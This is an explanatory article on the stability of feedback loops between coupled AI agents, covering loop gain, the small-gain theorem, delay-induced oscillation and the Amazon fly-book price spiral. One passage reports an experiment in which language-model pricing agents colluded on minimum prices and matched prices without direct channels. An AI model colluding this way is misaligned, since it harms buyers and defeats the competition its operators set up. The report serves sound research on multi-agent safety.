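# Stability analysis of feedback loops formed by coupled AI agents

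## How agents that react to each other form a feedback loop

An AI agent is a program that takes in information, chooses a next step and carries it out, usually without a person approving each step. Most agents today run on a language model, and developers often put several to work on one task. For example, one agent might write code while another tests it. If each agent reacts to what the other produces, the two form a feedback loop. The loop can settle into steady work, swing back and forth without end, or escalate until something outside stops it. The last two can happen even when each agent behaves well by itself. Control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies self-regulating systems, offers methods for predicting how a given loop will behave.

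*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), a textbook for scientists and engineers, uses "feedback" to mean that two or more changing systems influence each other. One of its early examples is the governor of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outward and close the throttle; the engine slows, the balls drop back and the throttle opens again. Its example of feedback gone wrong is a microphone with the amplification too high for the room. In both cases each part drives the other, so reasoning from cause to effect is circular and one has to analyse the parts together.

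An agent's *policy* is the rule, learned or written, that determines its actions from its observations. A *coupling* is a connection that makes one agent's output part of another's input. The *interface* is whatever carries the couplings, such as a message channel or a shared file, along with its limits and timing rules. Couplings form a *feedback loop* when they make a closed chain, so that an agent's output eventually affects its own input. Removing one of these couplings opens the loop. *Loop parameters* are properties of the connection that can change while every policy stays the same: message delay, how strongly one output affects the next input, when each agent runs, and the number of agents.

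### A writer and a reviewer

In a hypothetical example, a writing agent drafts a product description and a reviewing agent comments on its length. The writer starts each draft from scratch. If its inbox is empty, it writes 800 words. Otherwise, it adds up the changes requested in the notes, adjusts the 800-word length by the total, and empties the inbox. The reviewer compares each draft with a guideline of 800 words and sends a note requesting a change of half the difference, so if a draft is 100 words too long, the reviewer asks for a cut of 50.

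Suppose a client pastes 100 extra words into the first draft, bringing it to 900. The reviewer asks for a cut of 50, but the writer cuts 150, leaving 750. That is 50 too few, so the reviewer asks for 25 more, and the writer adds 75, bringing the draft to 825. The size of the error halves with each draft. Now suppose somebody puts the reviewer on a timer that runs it twice for every draft. It reads the same text and sends the same note both times, and the writer carries out both notes. On a faster timer, it runs four times per draft.

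| Reviewer runs per draft | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 750 | 825 | 788 | 806 | Settles |
| 2 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 700 | 900 | Oscillates |
| 4 | 900 | 600 | 1,200 | 0 | 2,400 | Runs away |

The two policies are the same in every row. The only difference is a loop parameter, the number of times the reviewer runs per draft. In the last row, the fourth draft has zero words. No draft can be shorter, so the pair then alternates between zero and 2,400 words. Real systems usually have some such limit, perhaps a spending cap or a maximum message length, so a runaway tends to grow only until it reaches the limit.

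In all three rows, 800 words is a *resting point*, or equilibrium: once the agents reach it, they stay there unless disturbed. A resting point is *stable* if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, which happens only in the first row. Åström and Murray call this "asymptotically stable" and let "stable" alone also cover systems that stay nearby without returning, but the stricter sense is more useful here. A pencil balanced on its tip is at an unstable resting point, because a slight push makes it fall.

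The reviewer's notes always push against the error. This is *negative feedback*, a response that opposes the change that caused it, and the steam governor works the same way. As the table shows, a correction in the right direction still makes the draft worse if it overshoots by more than the original error. *Positive feedback* is a response that reinforces the change that caused it. It arises if the reviewer also questions every unsupported claim and the writer answers each question with a new passage that contains claims of its own. If each answer prompts half a new question on average, eight questions lead to four, then two, then one, and the exchange dies out. If three such reviewers read the draft and each finds different faults, each answer prompts one and a half new questions on average, so the number of questions grows from 8 to 12, 18 and then 27, and the draft keeps getting longer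 without oscillating.

Real pairs of agents behave less regularly. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) ran a writer and a critic, both on a small language model, for six rounds on each of 60 test questions, and measured how far the meaning of each draft had moved from the one before, with 0 meaning no change. In one run from the project, the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, which resembles the first row of the table. But the length rose from 16 words to 162 over the same four drafts, so whether a loop has settled can depend on what one measures. Across the test questions, the distances shrank on average, but they shrank at every step in only about 5% of runs. An earlier version of the project had asserted a mathematical guarantee that the drafts converge. Shrivastava withdrew it because nobody has shown that a language model's revisions must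 get smaller.

Systems that write long reports can oscillate. *CogGen* (2026) describes one such system and calls the problem "contextual oscillation". Repairing one section worsens its conflict with another, and repairing that other section can bring the first conflict back, so the system may cycle forever. To prevent this, the system judges all the changes together and accepts them only if the whole report's score improves by some minimum amount.

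A feedback loop can be stable without its output being good or safe. In *AstroReview* (2025), a system that reviews and refines proposals for telescope time, the writing agent sometimes answered comments with near-duplicate edits while the reviewing agent repeated essentially the same comments. The exchange had settled without resolving the objections. In Shrivastava's test runs, choosing the highest-scoring draft from each run afterward, instead of the sixth and last, would have raised the average quality score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gap is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a draft's quality, but there is little sign that the loops settled on their best drafts.

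### Why two stable agents can make an unstable pair

Suppose a developer tests the writer alone. She puts four notes in its inbox, each requesting a 50-word cut, and gets a 600-word draft both times she runs the test. Slightly different notes produce a slightly different draft. She then tests the reviewer alone on a 900-word text, and it requests a 50-word cut every time. Neither agent drifts or overreacts, so both pass. When she connects them with the timer set to four runs per draft, the text shrinks to nothing within three revisions.

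Her tests were sound, but in each of them she chose the input and logged the agent's output, so nothing the agent did could change what it received next. Once the agents are connected, the writer's response to a disturbance returns through the reviewer as a new disturbance. Whether the disturbance dies out or grows depends on whether it comes back smaller or larger. With four notes per draft, an error of 100 words comes back as an error of 200 in the other direction. Neither policy specifies this doubling. It results from the combination of the reviewer's halving, the writer's adding-up and the timer, and any test of one agent leaves out two of the three.

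Tests of single agents cannot establish that the connected system is stable. But if the tests record how strongly each agent responds, and not just whether it passes, one can sometimes use the small-gain theorem to combine these measurements into a guarantee that the whole loop is stable.

Fields that build systems out of modules have long known that stable parts can form an unstable loop. *Modular decomposition and analysis of biological networks* (2014) describes this for networks of genes and proteins. In the simpler kinds of connection it treats, if every module turns a bounded input into a bounded output, so does the whole system. This "is no longer true" for a feedback connection, which may also give the system several equilibria, some stable and others unstable. An unstable part can also belong to a stable loop. Åström and Murray recount that the Wright brothers made their aeroplane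 unstable to improve its manoeuvrability, and that it stayed up because the pilot kept correcting it. Sperry's autopilot later automated those corrections.

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) derives a condition under which a system with an AI agent in its control loop stays stable. The combined effects of delay, the agent's adaptation, and its switching between strategies must stay within a single margin, and effects that are harmless separately may use up that margin together. Eslami and Yu remark that when different agents govern different effects, no single agent can in general verify the condition on its own. However, they analyse only one agent and leave the case of several to future work.

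Writers on AI safety have reached similar conclusions about properties other than stability. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group, where "unsafe" means that an agent runs a dangerous program. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues more broadly that good behaviour by every model in a network does not guarantee control of the network. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and advises testing agents together even if each has already passed a safety evaluation.

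### How a language-model agent fits the scheme

The writer and reviewer above follow arithmetic rules, but the same terms apply to a language-model agent, which reads and produces text. Its input is its *context*, everything the model is given when it produces its next output. Franco and Gershenson define the context as the original prompt plus whatever the agent's tools have returned since, and the policy as the strategy that yields a next action for any given context. In a system of several agents, each agent's context also includes messages from the others, which couples them. An agent's output is a message or an action. Actions can couple agents that never exchange messages, for instance when both edit the same file.

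This separates policies from loop parameters fairly cleanly. The model and its instructions are part of an agent's policy, while how often the agent runs and how long its messages wait in a queue are loop parameters.

*Delay* is the time, or the number of rounds, between an event and the response to it. A language-model agent adds delay because it takes time to respond, and by then the context behind its response is out of date. Suppose the reviewer needs three minutes to read a draft and two more to look something up, while the writer produces a new draft every two minutes. Each note then arrives two drafts late. Eslami and Yu add the delays from reasoning, tool calls and changes of plan into one total, which reduces their stability margin.

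Du and Chan's survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (September 2026) gives a fuller list that matches features of language models to problems engineers know from controlling machines over a network. The first two columns below follow that list, and the third applies it to the writer and reviewer.

| Language-model feature | Counterpart in networked control | In the writer–reviewer pair |
|---|---|---|
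| Time the model takes to answer | Delay | A note concerns a draft that the writer has already replaced |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost message; the last setting stays in force | The writer goes on working from the previous note |
| Plausible but wrong output | Disturbance of limited size | A note objects to a sentence that is not in the draft |
| Output made of discrete tokens | Quantization, a form of rounding | The reviewer grades in whole marks and cannot express 3.4 |
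| Calls at irregular times | Sampling triggered by events | The reviewer runs only when a new draft comes in |
| Rate limits | Limited communication capacity | Notes wait in a queue |

Each entry in the middle column comes with decades of mathematics, but it is less clear how much of that mathematics carries over to AI agents. In Du and Chan's arrangement, the language model is a slow supervisor that adjusts the goals and settings of a fast conventional controller, and the controller keeps the machine stable from one moment to the next. Two language-model agents that react to each other can be described in the same terms, but they have no such controller to keep them stable. The third row also relies on the assumption that wrong outputs are seldom very wrong. And because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, the resting point of a real pair is better pictured as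 a range of similar drafts than as one fixed text. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure these quantities well enough to predict how a real loop will behave.

### Two things that are not instability of the loop

The first is an error that travels down a one-way chain. A research agent gives the writer a wrong launch date, the writer puts it in the draft, and a publishing agent posts the draft. The error may do more damage at each step, but nothing returns to the research agent, and the process ends when the last agent has acted. Correcting the date at the source fixes the next run. A feedback loop, however, can keep going after its cause has disappeared. In the oscillating row of the table, the client's 100 extra words were gone by the second draft, because the writer composes each draft afresh, but the length kept swinging. Casper and colleagues also list error transmission and feedback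 loops as separate risks.

The other case is a single agent running on its own output. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) repeatedly fed a model's output back to the same model. When the instruction was to paraphrase, the texts converged on one stable meaning. When it was to negate, they drifted without converging. Tacheny also defined a third pattern, cycling among a few meanings, but no run produced it. This is also a feedback loop, since the output becomes the next input, but it contains only one policy, and whether the model converged or drifted depended on its instruction. A developer can therefore find the problem by running the agent on its own output for long enough, before connecting it to anything else. The problem with the writer and the reviewer would not have appeared however long either ran alone.

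## Loop gain: whether a disturbance grows or shrinks

An agent's *gain* is the size of a change in its output divided by the size of the input change that caused it. In the earlier example, the reviewer's gain is 0.5 and the writer's is 1, 2 or 4, depending on the timer. The *loop gain* is the product of the gains around the loop, and it is the factor by which one full trip multiplies a disturbance. For the three timer settings it is 0.5, 1 and 2, so the error halved, stayed the same size or doubled with each draft. Because the reviewer's notes are negative feedback, the loop gain also has a minus sign, so the drafts alternate between too short and too long.

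A disturbance grows or shrinks geometrically. With a loop gain of L, a disturbance of size d becomes d × Lⁿ after n trips around the loop. Ten trips at a loop gain of 0.9 reduce it to about a third of its original size, while ten trips at 1.1 multiply it by 2.6. This assumes that the gains stay constant and that each agent reacts only to the latest output it has seen. Two pricing programs on Amazon met both conditions almost exactly in 2011.

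### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he repeatedly reloaded the page and traced the million-dollar prices to a loop between the sellers' programs. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

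The loop gain is the product of the two multipliers, 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429. Each daily round therefore raised both prices by almost 27%, and they doubled about every three days. When the laboratory first looked, the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91 and the more expensive one cost $2,198,177.95. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* reports the second price. The table starts from these two prices and applies the multipliers.

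| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 5 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 8 | $11.59 million | $14.73 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The calculation closely matches what Eisen saw. He recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day, and the price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

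Each rule makes some business sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and needed a markup to cover buying one elsewhere if someone ordered it. Given profnath's multiplier, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made the prices keep rising. A 1% markup would have doubled them about every twelve weeks, slowly enough to look like an ordinary rise in the price of a rare book.

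On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. This changed the prices but not the rules, so the loop gain was still above one. At the old rate the pair would have been back at $23.7 million in about seven weeks. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports a price of $237.19 on April 23, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reports $976.98 for the following Monday. The price was climbing again, though these figures do not fit the old multipliers exactly, so somebody may have adjusted the rules or their timing.

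### What it takes to settle at a sensible price

A loop gain below one would also have led these sellers to unreasonable prices. If two sellers of a $40 book each undercut the other by 5%, the loop gain is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the book costs about $14 after ten rounds and about 40 cents after 45. When both rules only multiply the rival's price, zero is the only resting point unless the loop gain is exactly one. Prices fall toward zero if the gain is below one and move away from it if the gain is above one.

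The remedy is to anchor each price to something outside the loop, such as the seller's own cost. For example, let two sellers use these rules:

- A's price = $10 + 0.5 × B's price
- B's price = $4 + 0.8 × A's price

Both prices stay at $20 once they reach it, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 and 4 + 0.8 × 20 both equal 20. The loop gain is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If a typing error sets A's price to $120, B raises its price to $100, and A's price then falls to $60, $36, $26.40 and $22.56 over the next four rounds. Each round multiplies the excess of A's price over $20 by 0.4, so it shrinks from $100 to $40, $16, $6.40 and $2.56.

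Substituting one rule into the other gives the resting price for any such pair:

A's resting price = (A's cost term + A's gain × B's cost term) ÷ (1 − loop gain)

Because the formula divides by 1 − loop gain, a permanent $3 rise in A's cost term raises its resting price by $5 when the loop gain is 0.4, but by $30 when the loop gain is 0.9. A stable loop can therefore still amplify every lasting change. With the two Amazon multipliers in place of 0.5 and 0.8, the formula gives a resting price of about minus $52, so no positive price is a resting point, and the prices climb from any starting level despite the cost terms.

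### The small-gain theorem

Most agents do not multiply a disturbance by a fixed amount. A reviewing agent may ignore small errors and overreact to large ones, or its responses may change over time. Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, proved what is now called the small-gain theorem, which covers such cases. The theorem requires a stricter definition of gain, which KTH's lecture notes *EL2620 Nonlinear Control* (2010) give as the largest amplification from input to output over all possible inputs. If the product of these worst-case gains around the loop is less than one, disturbances of limited size have effects of limited size.

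The proof is short enough to follow with numbers. Let agents A and B have worst-case gains of 0.5 and 0.8, and let some outside event add a disturbance of total size 30 to A's input. Call the total disturbance at A's input x, counting everything that later comes back around the loop. A turns x into at most 0.5x, and B turns that into at most 0.4x. The total is at most the outside disturbance plus what comes back:

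x ≤ 30 + 0.4x

Hence 0.6x ≤ 30, so x is at most 50. Summing the successive trips around the loop, 30 + 12 + 4.8 + ..., gives the same number. If the product of the gains were one, the inequality would be x ≤ 30 + x, which is true for every x and so gives no bound. A full proof first applies the argument to a finite time interval, to ensure that x is finite, and then extends the interval indefinitely.

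The argument does not depend on how the agents work internally. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, regard this as the strength of the approach, since it predicts the general behaviour of a feedback system from only rough information about its parts. That is attractive for language models, whose policies nobody can write down as equations. But the bound on the gain must hold for every input. An agent that makes small edits 99 times and rewrites the entire document the hundredth time has a large worst-case gain, and a modest set of tests could easily miss the rewrite.

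The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, because it considers only the size of the responses, not their sign or timing. Suppose a more cautious writing agent moves only a tenth of the way toward the requested length with each draft. Its reviewer overreacts threefold, so when a draft is 100 words too long, it requests one that is 300 words too short. The writer moves a tenth of the 400-word distance, so the next draft is 60 words too long, then 36, then about 22, and the loop is stable. If the reviewer's sign is reversed, so that it requests a draft 300 words too long, the excess grows from 100 words to 120, 144 and then about 173. In both versions the writer's gain is 1, since it eventually reaches any length that the reviewer keeps requesting, and the reviewer's gain is 3. The product is therefore 3 in both cases, and the theorem doesn't guarantee stability for either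 loop.

The KTH lecture notes give an engineering example with an even wider gap. A process with a worst-case gain of 2 receives corrective feedback of adjustable strength K. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability only for K below one half, but a complete analysis of the linear version shows that the loop is stable no matter how large K is. If the feedback reinforced changes instead of opposing them, one half would be the true limit.

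For linear systems, a broader condition recovers some of what the theorem leaves out. *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis* (Ponomarev, 2026) uses such a condition, under which a loop is stable if, at each frequency, either the product of the gains is below one or the combined phase stays clear of half a cycle. Phase is the position of a response within the cycle of the swing that caused it, and a correction that lags by half a cycle pushes in the same direction as the error. Gains are easier to combine in practice, because multiplying the gains of any number of systems in a row gives an upper limit on their overall gain, while phases are much harder to combine when each system handles several signals at once.

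NASA's *Robust Control Design and Analysis* (2025), a lecture from an agency workshop, considers a known system connected to an uncertain part. If a limit on its gain is all that one knows about the uncertain part, the small-gain condition is necessary as well as sufficient to guarantee stability, because whenever it fails one can construct a part within the limit that destabilizes the loop. A developer who connects her agent to agents of unknown design is in much the same position. If the condition fails, the loop may still be stable with the agents she encounters, but she has no guarantee.

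### More than two agents

With three or more agents there are many routes by which a disturbance can return to where it started, and checking the routes one at a time is not enough. Suppose that agents A, B and C all act at the same time in each round, and that each adds up the latest changes by the other two and responds with 0.6 times the sum. Any two of them, taken as a pair, have a loop gain of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The longer route from A to B to C and back has an even lower one, 0.216. Every loop in the network, taken singly, damps disturbances quickly. Yet a disturbance of 10 at agent A develops as follows:

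| Round | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 4.32 | 6.48 | 6.48 | 17.28 |
| 4 | 7.78 | 6.48 | 6.48 | 20.74 |

In the three-agent network, each agent's change reaches two others, and each of them passes on 0.6 of it, so the total disturbance grows by a factor of 1.2 every round. A change takes two rounds to go once around the loop in a pair. Over those two rounds, the three-agent network multiplies the disturbance by 1.44, compared with 0.36 for the pair.

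The general method is to write the gains into a square table, the *gain matrix*, with one row and one column for each agent. The entry in row B and column A records how strongly B responds to A. Applying the matrix to a list of disturbances gives the next round's list. After many rounds, the fastest-growing pattern of disturbances dominates, and it grows each round by a factor called the *spectral radius* of the matrix. For the three agents, that pattern is an equal disturbance at all of them, and the spectral radius is 1.2. The network counterpart of the small-gain theorem requires a spectral radius below one. *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks* (Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth, 2005) extended this condition to networks in which each gain may vary with the size of the disturbance.

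The number of agents has a large effect on stability. If each of n agents responds to the sum of all the others with gain g, the spectral radius is g × (n − 1). At a gain of 0.6, two agents are stable but three are not. Eleven agents would need gains below 0.1. How an agent combines its inputs matters just as much. If each of the three agents responded to the average of the other two instead of their sum, the growth factor would fall to 0.6 and stay there however many agents joined. For networks too large or changeable for anyone to know their size, Noroozi, Mironchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Small-gain theorem for stability, cooperative control and distributed observation of infinite networks*, derived a version of the condition that covers infinitely many systems.

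The spectral radius describes only the long run. If B responds to A with a gain of 5 and A responds to B with a gain of 0.1, the loop gain is 0.5 and every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of 10 at A first becomes one of 50 at B, which may be enough to do harm. The lecture notes from KTH give students a blunt warning on this point, that "eigenvalues are not gains". (The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue.)

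Jamshidi (2026) applied these ideas to language models in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, which studied how false claims spread among six agents that answered factual questions over five rounds and read one another's answers. Each entry of the matrix is the probability that one agent adopts another's claim. For each network, Jamshidi reports a "reproduction number", a term from epidemiology that here means the average of the matrix's row sums. It equals the spectral radius if all agents receive the same total influence. The table gives the results under attack, for instance when a compromised agent plants false claims. The third column shows how errors would change over the four steps from the first round to the last if each step multiplied them by the reproduction number.

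| Network | Reproduction number | Implied change in errors | Measured change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.86 | × 0.55 | × 1.18 |
| Fully connected | 1.13 | × 1.63 | × 1.37 |
| A few highly connected hubs | 1.21 | × 2.14 | × 1.45 |

The loop gain ranks the three networks correctly, but it is wrong for the ring, where errors should have shrunk by almost half and instead rose by 18%. One plausible reason is that the agents kept making new errors. If one new error arises per round and the loop multiplies the existing ones by 0.86, the total climbs from 1 to 1.86 to 2.6 and levels off near 7. A loop gain below one ensures that each disturbance dies out, but the total number of errors also depends on how fast new ones arise.

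*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) reports an experiment in which new errors reversed the ranking that the spectral radius predicted. Copies of a small language model updated a set of values over twelve steps, arranged as a chain, as a star with a central judge, or as a mesh in which peers criticized one another and voted. Parks and Alharthi calculated the spectral radius of a related matrix, which adds up each agent's influence over all later steps. It was 1 for the chain and 10 for the other two, so the chain should have been the steadiest. Instead, the chain had the largest cumulative error, about 2,090, compared with 1,240 for the mesh and 1,180 for the star. Each agent in the chain added a small random error and passed it on, whereas the judge and the vote averaged such errors away. The experiment tested only three arrangements of one model, which is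 thin evidence for any ranking. Parks and Alharthi also derived the matrix from the wiring diagram alone, without measuring how strongly the agents responded to one another, so the result is weak evidence of how well measured gains would predict error.

### Stable prices that are bad for buyers

Loop gain does not measure whether a resting point is good. If the two sellers raise their cost terms from $10 and $4 to $100 and $40, both prices settle at $200 instead of $20. The loop gain is still 0.4, so the new price is exactly as stable as the old one.

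Language-model agents can find such a resting point by themselves. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers put three to eight agents into a Bertrand pricing game, a standard model of competition in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers favour the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximize its own profit. In the simplest version of the theory, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they quickly began to collude. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using only a public board of listings.

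Anthropic does not report moving one of the prices to see whether it would return to its earlier level, so the experiment shows that the prices settled but not that they were stable. Exact matching would give a loop gain of one, so a shared shift in price would neither grow nor fade, and any price could persist. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer. The million-dollar price of the book was absurd enough that somebody noticed and reset it, whereas sellers who all charge the same steady price look like an orderly market.

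## Delay: how late corrections cause oscillation

The writing agent in the earlier example composes each draft from scratch, so late notes alone do not make the loop unstable. Suppose the reviewer runs once per draft but its notes arrive five drafts late. A draft 100 words too long still leads to one 50 words too short, but later, so the error dies out more slowly. When nothing carries over from one draft to the next, a loop gain below one keeps the pair stable whatever the delay.

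Delay does much more harm if the writer edits the draft it already has. Let it apply each note to the current text, while the reviewer still asks for a change of half the difference from 800 words. The error then follows this rule:

next error = current error − α × (error ℓ rounds ago)

Here α is the strength of the correction, set to 0.5, and ℓ is the lag, or how many rounds out of date the reviewer's information is. The table shows how far the draft is from 800 words if it starts at 900. Until the reviewer receives the first revision, its notes are about the original draft.

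| Round | Error at lag 0 | Error at lag 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 12.5 | −50 |
| 4 | 6.3 | −100 |
| 6 | 1.6 | −200 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −225 |
| 12 | under 0.1 | 25 |
| 17 | under 0.1 | 462.5 |
| 27 | under 0.1 | −947 |

At lag 5, the second cut brings the draft to 800 words. But the next four notes still concern the 900-word version, so the writer cuts another 200. The first request for more text takes effect in round 9, when the draft is already 225 words too short. Such requests continue until round 17, although the draft passes 800 words again in round 12. Each swing is about twice as large as the one before, and by round 27 the rule produces a negative word count. Every note was correct about the version the reviewer had read. A firm makes the same mistake when it keeps reordering stock because its earlier orders haven't arrived.

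### The strongest correction a loop can take

The loop is stable if α is above zero and below a ceiling that depends only on the lag:

ceiling on α = 2 sin(π/(4ℓ + 2))

Matsunaga (1999) gives an equivalent form of the condition in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*. He credits the condition to Kuruklis and to Levin and May, who published their version in a population biology journal in 1976.

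| Lag (rounds) | No overshoot up to | Stable below | Length of one full swing at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 3 | 0.105 | 0.445 | 14 rounds |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |

The first round of delay halves the ceiling, and five rounds cut it to a seventh. The second column gives the strongest correction that removes a constant error without overshooting. This limit falls even faster, to a fifteenth after five rounds. A reviewer that asks for half the excess to be removed is well within the ceiling at lag 0 or 1 but exceeds it at lag 3.

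The formula follows from the case where the loop is exactly at the ceiling and the error oscillates in a wave of constant height. A wave falls fastest as it passes zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak. The correction is proportional to the old error, so it is strongest when the old error was at its peak. To sustain the wave, the correction must therefore use information that is a quarter of a cycle old. The change between two rounds is centred halfway between them, so the information is effectively ℓ + ½ rounds old, and a full cycle takes four times as long, 4ℓ + 2 rounds. The largest correction must also match the wave's largest change in one round, which is 2 sin(π/N) times its height for a cycle of N rounds. Setting N to 4ℓ + 2 gives the ceiling.

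The correction is therefore strongest just as the error reaches zero. Matsunaga also proves that increasing α further never restores stability, so an overcorrecting agent cannot stabilize the loop by correcting harder.

His main result extends the condition to two quantities, such as a draft's length and reading difficulty. If side effects turn every correction 45° away from the right direction, the ceiling on correction strength at lag 2 falls from 0.618 to 0.313. At 90°, corrections of any strength are unstable.

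### Delay in continuous time

For an agent that corrects continuously instead of in rounds, the gain is a rate: the share of the error that it removes per unit of time. The condition for stability becomes

gain × delay < π/2 (about 1.57)

At the stability limit, the error oscillates with constant amplitude and the delay is a quarter of a cycle. The steepest slope of this wave is its amplitude times π/2 divided by the delay. The correction must produce that slope, and its largest value is the amplitude times the correction rate, so the maximum delay is π/2 divided by the correction rate. An agent that corrects an error at a rate of 10% per minute therefore tolerates a delay of up to 15.7 minutes, while one that corrects at 50% per minute tolerates only 3.1 minutes.

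The two versions agree closely once the lag is at least one round. Multiplying the ceiling by ℓ + ½ gives 1.5 at lag 1 and approaches 1.57 at longer lags. The extra half round arises because agents act at intervals and cannot respond to anything between actions. Du and Chan outline a guarantee that includes this effect for a language model that supervises a conventional controller. If the controller would be stable with ideal settings and the model's errors are limited in size, the system stays within a distance of its target that grows with the model's errors and the time between calls to the model.

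### Damped, growing and sustained oscillation

An oscillation is *damped* if each swing is smaller than the last. With a lag of 5 and α reduced to 0.2, the 100-word excess becomes a shortfall of 60 words, then an excess of 34, and continues to shrink toward zero. The loop overshoots but is stable. An oscillation is *growing* if each swing is larger than the last, as at α = 0.5 in the table above. It is *sustained* if the swings stay the same size. At lag 1 and α = 1, an error of 100 goes to 0, −100, −100, 0, 100 and 100, and then the cycle repeats.

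Under the simple rule, an oscillation continues at a constant size only if α exactly equals the ceiling, which would be a coincidence. Real loops sustain oscillations mostly because of *saturation*, meaning that a response stops increasing once the error is large enough. Suppose the writer never changes more than 50 words in one revision. With α = 0.5 and a lag of 5, the errors are the same as before until they reach −225. But the error then rises only to +225 before returning to −225, so the draft keeps moving between 575 and 1,025 words, repeating every 22 rounds.

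The cap turns growth into a bounded cycle because it limits the correction to a smaller fraction of large errors. For errors up to 100 words, the writer corrects half, which is above the ceiling of 0.285, so small errors grow. For an error of 225 words, the capped correction of 50 words is only 0.22 of the error, below the ceiling, so growth stops. A draft that starts 1,000 words too long ends up in the same cycle.

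In Wright's equation, a much-studied example of this, a quantity changes at a rate of −α × (its value one time unit ago) × (1 + its current value). The last factor approaches zero as the quantity approaches −1, so the quantity can never fall below −1, just as a draft cannot have fewer than zero words. For small disturbances, the equation reduces to the continuous rule above, so they die out when α is below π/2. In 1955 Wright proved that large disturbances also die out for α up to 1.5, and *A proof of Wright's conjecture* (2017) extended this result to all α below π/2. Above π/2, the quantity can cycle, staying on each side of zero for longer than the delay. *A proof of Jones' conjecture* (2018) completed the proof that there is exactly one such cycle for each α above π/2. The quantity returns to this cycle after a small disturbance, even though the resting point at zero is unstable.

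*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports bounded cycles in a model where agents receive punishments late. But passing the ceiling does not guarantee a bounded cycle. If an agent reacted more than proportionally to large errors, perhaps by rewriting the whole document, the swings would grow faster.

### Late verification in a group of agents

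Many teams of language-model agents include a verifier that checks the others' claims, but a false claim can spread while the verifier checks it. In *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Itkin (2026) asked whether verification that is too late or too strong can itself destabilize a group. Itkin published the paper in June and substantially revised it in September.

The model represents each agent's belief about a claim as a number, and its error as the distance from the truth. Some agents, the correctors, have the evidence and always hold the true value. Every other agent updates its error in each round:

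next error = (error after averaging with neighbours) − α × (error ℓ rounds ago) + (push from faulty agents)

The averaging step comes from research on how groups of machines reach agreement. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber et al., 2007) shows that a group converges on a common value if, in every round, each agent moves toward its neighbours by less than 1/d of the gap to each one, where d is the largest number of neighbours that any agent has. Without this limit, two agents could each adopt the other's belief outright and keep swapping beliefs forever.

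Itkin shows that the errors in such a group can be split into independent patterns, and that each pattern behaves like a single number:

next size = a × current size − α × (size ℓ rounds ago)

The number a is the share of a pattern that one round of averaging leaves in place. It is close to 1 for an error that nearly all the agents share, because they cannot average it away among themselves. Only contact with a corrector reduces it. The two kinds of writer at the start of this section fit the same formula. The one that starts from scratch has a = 0, and the one that edits has a = 1. At a lag of 2, the ceiling on α falls as a rises:

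| Share left by averaging (a) | Ceiling on α at lag 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 |
| 0.9 | 0.647 |
| approaching 1 | 0.618 |

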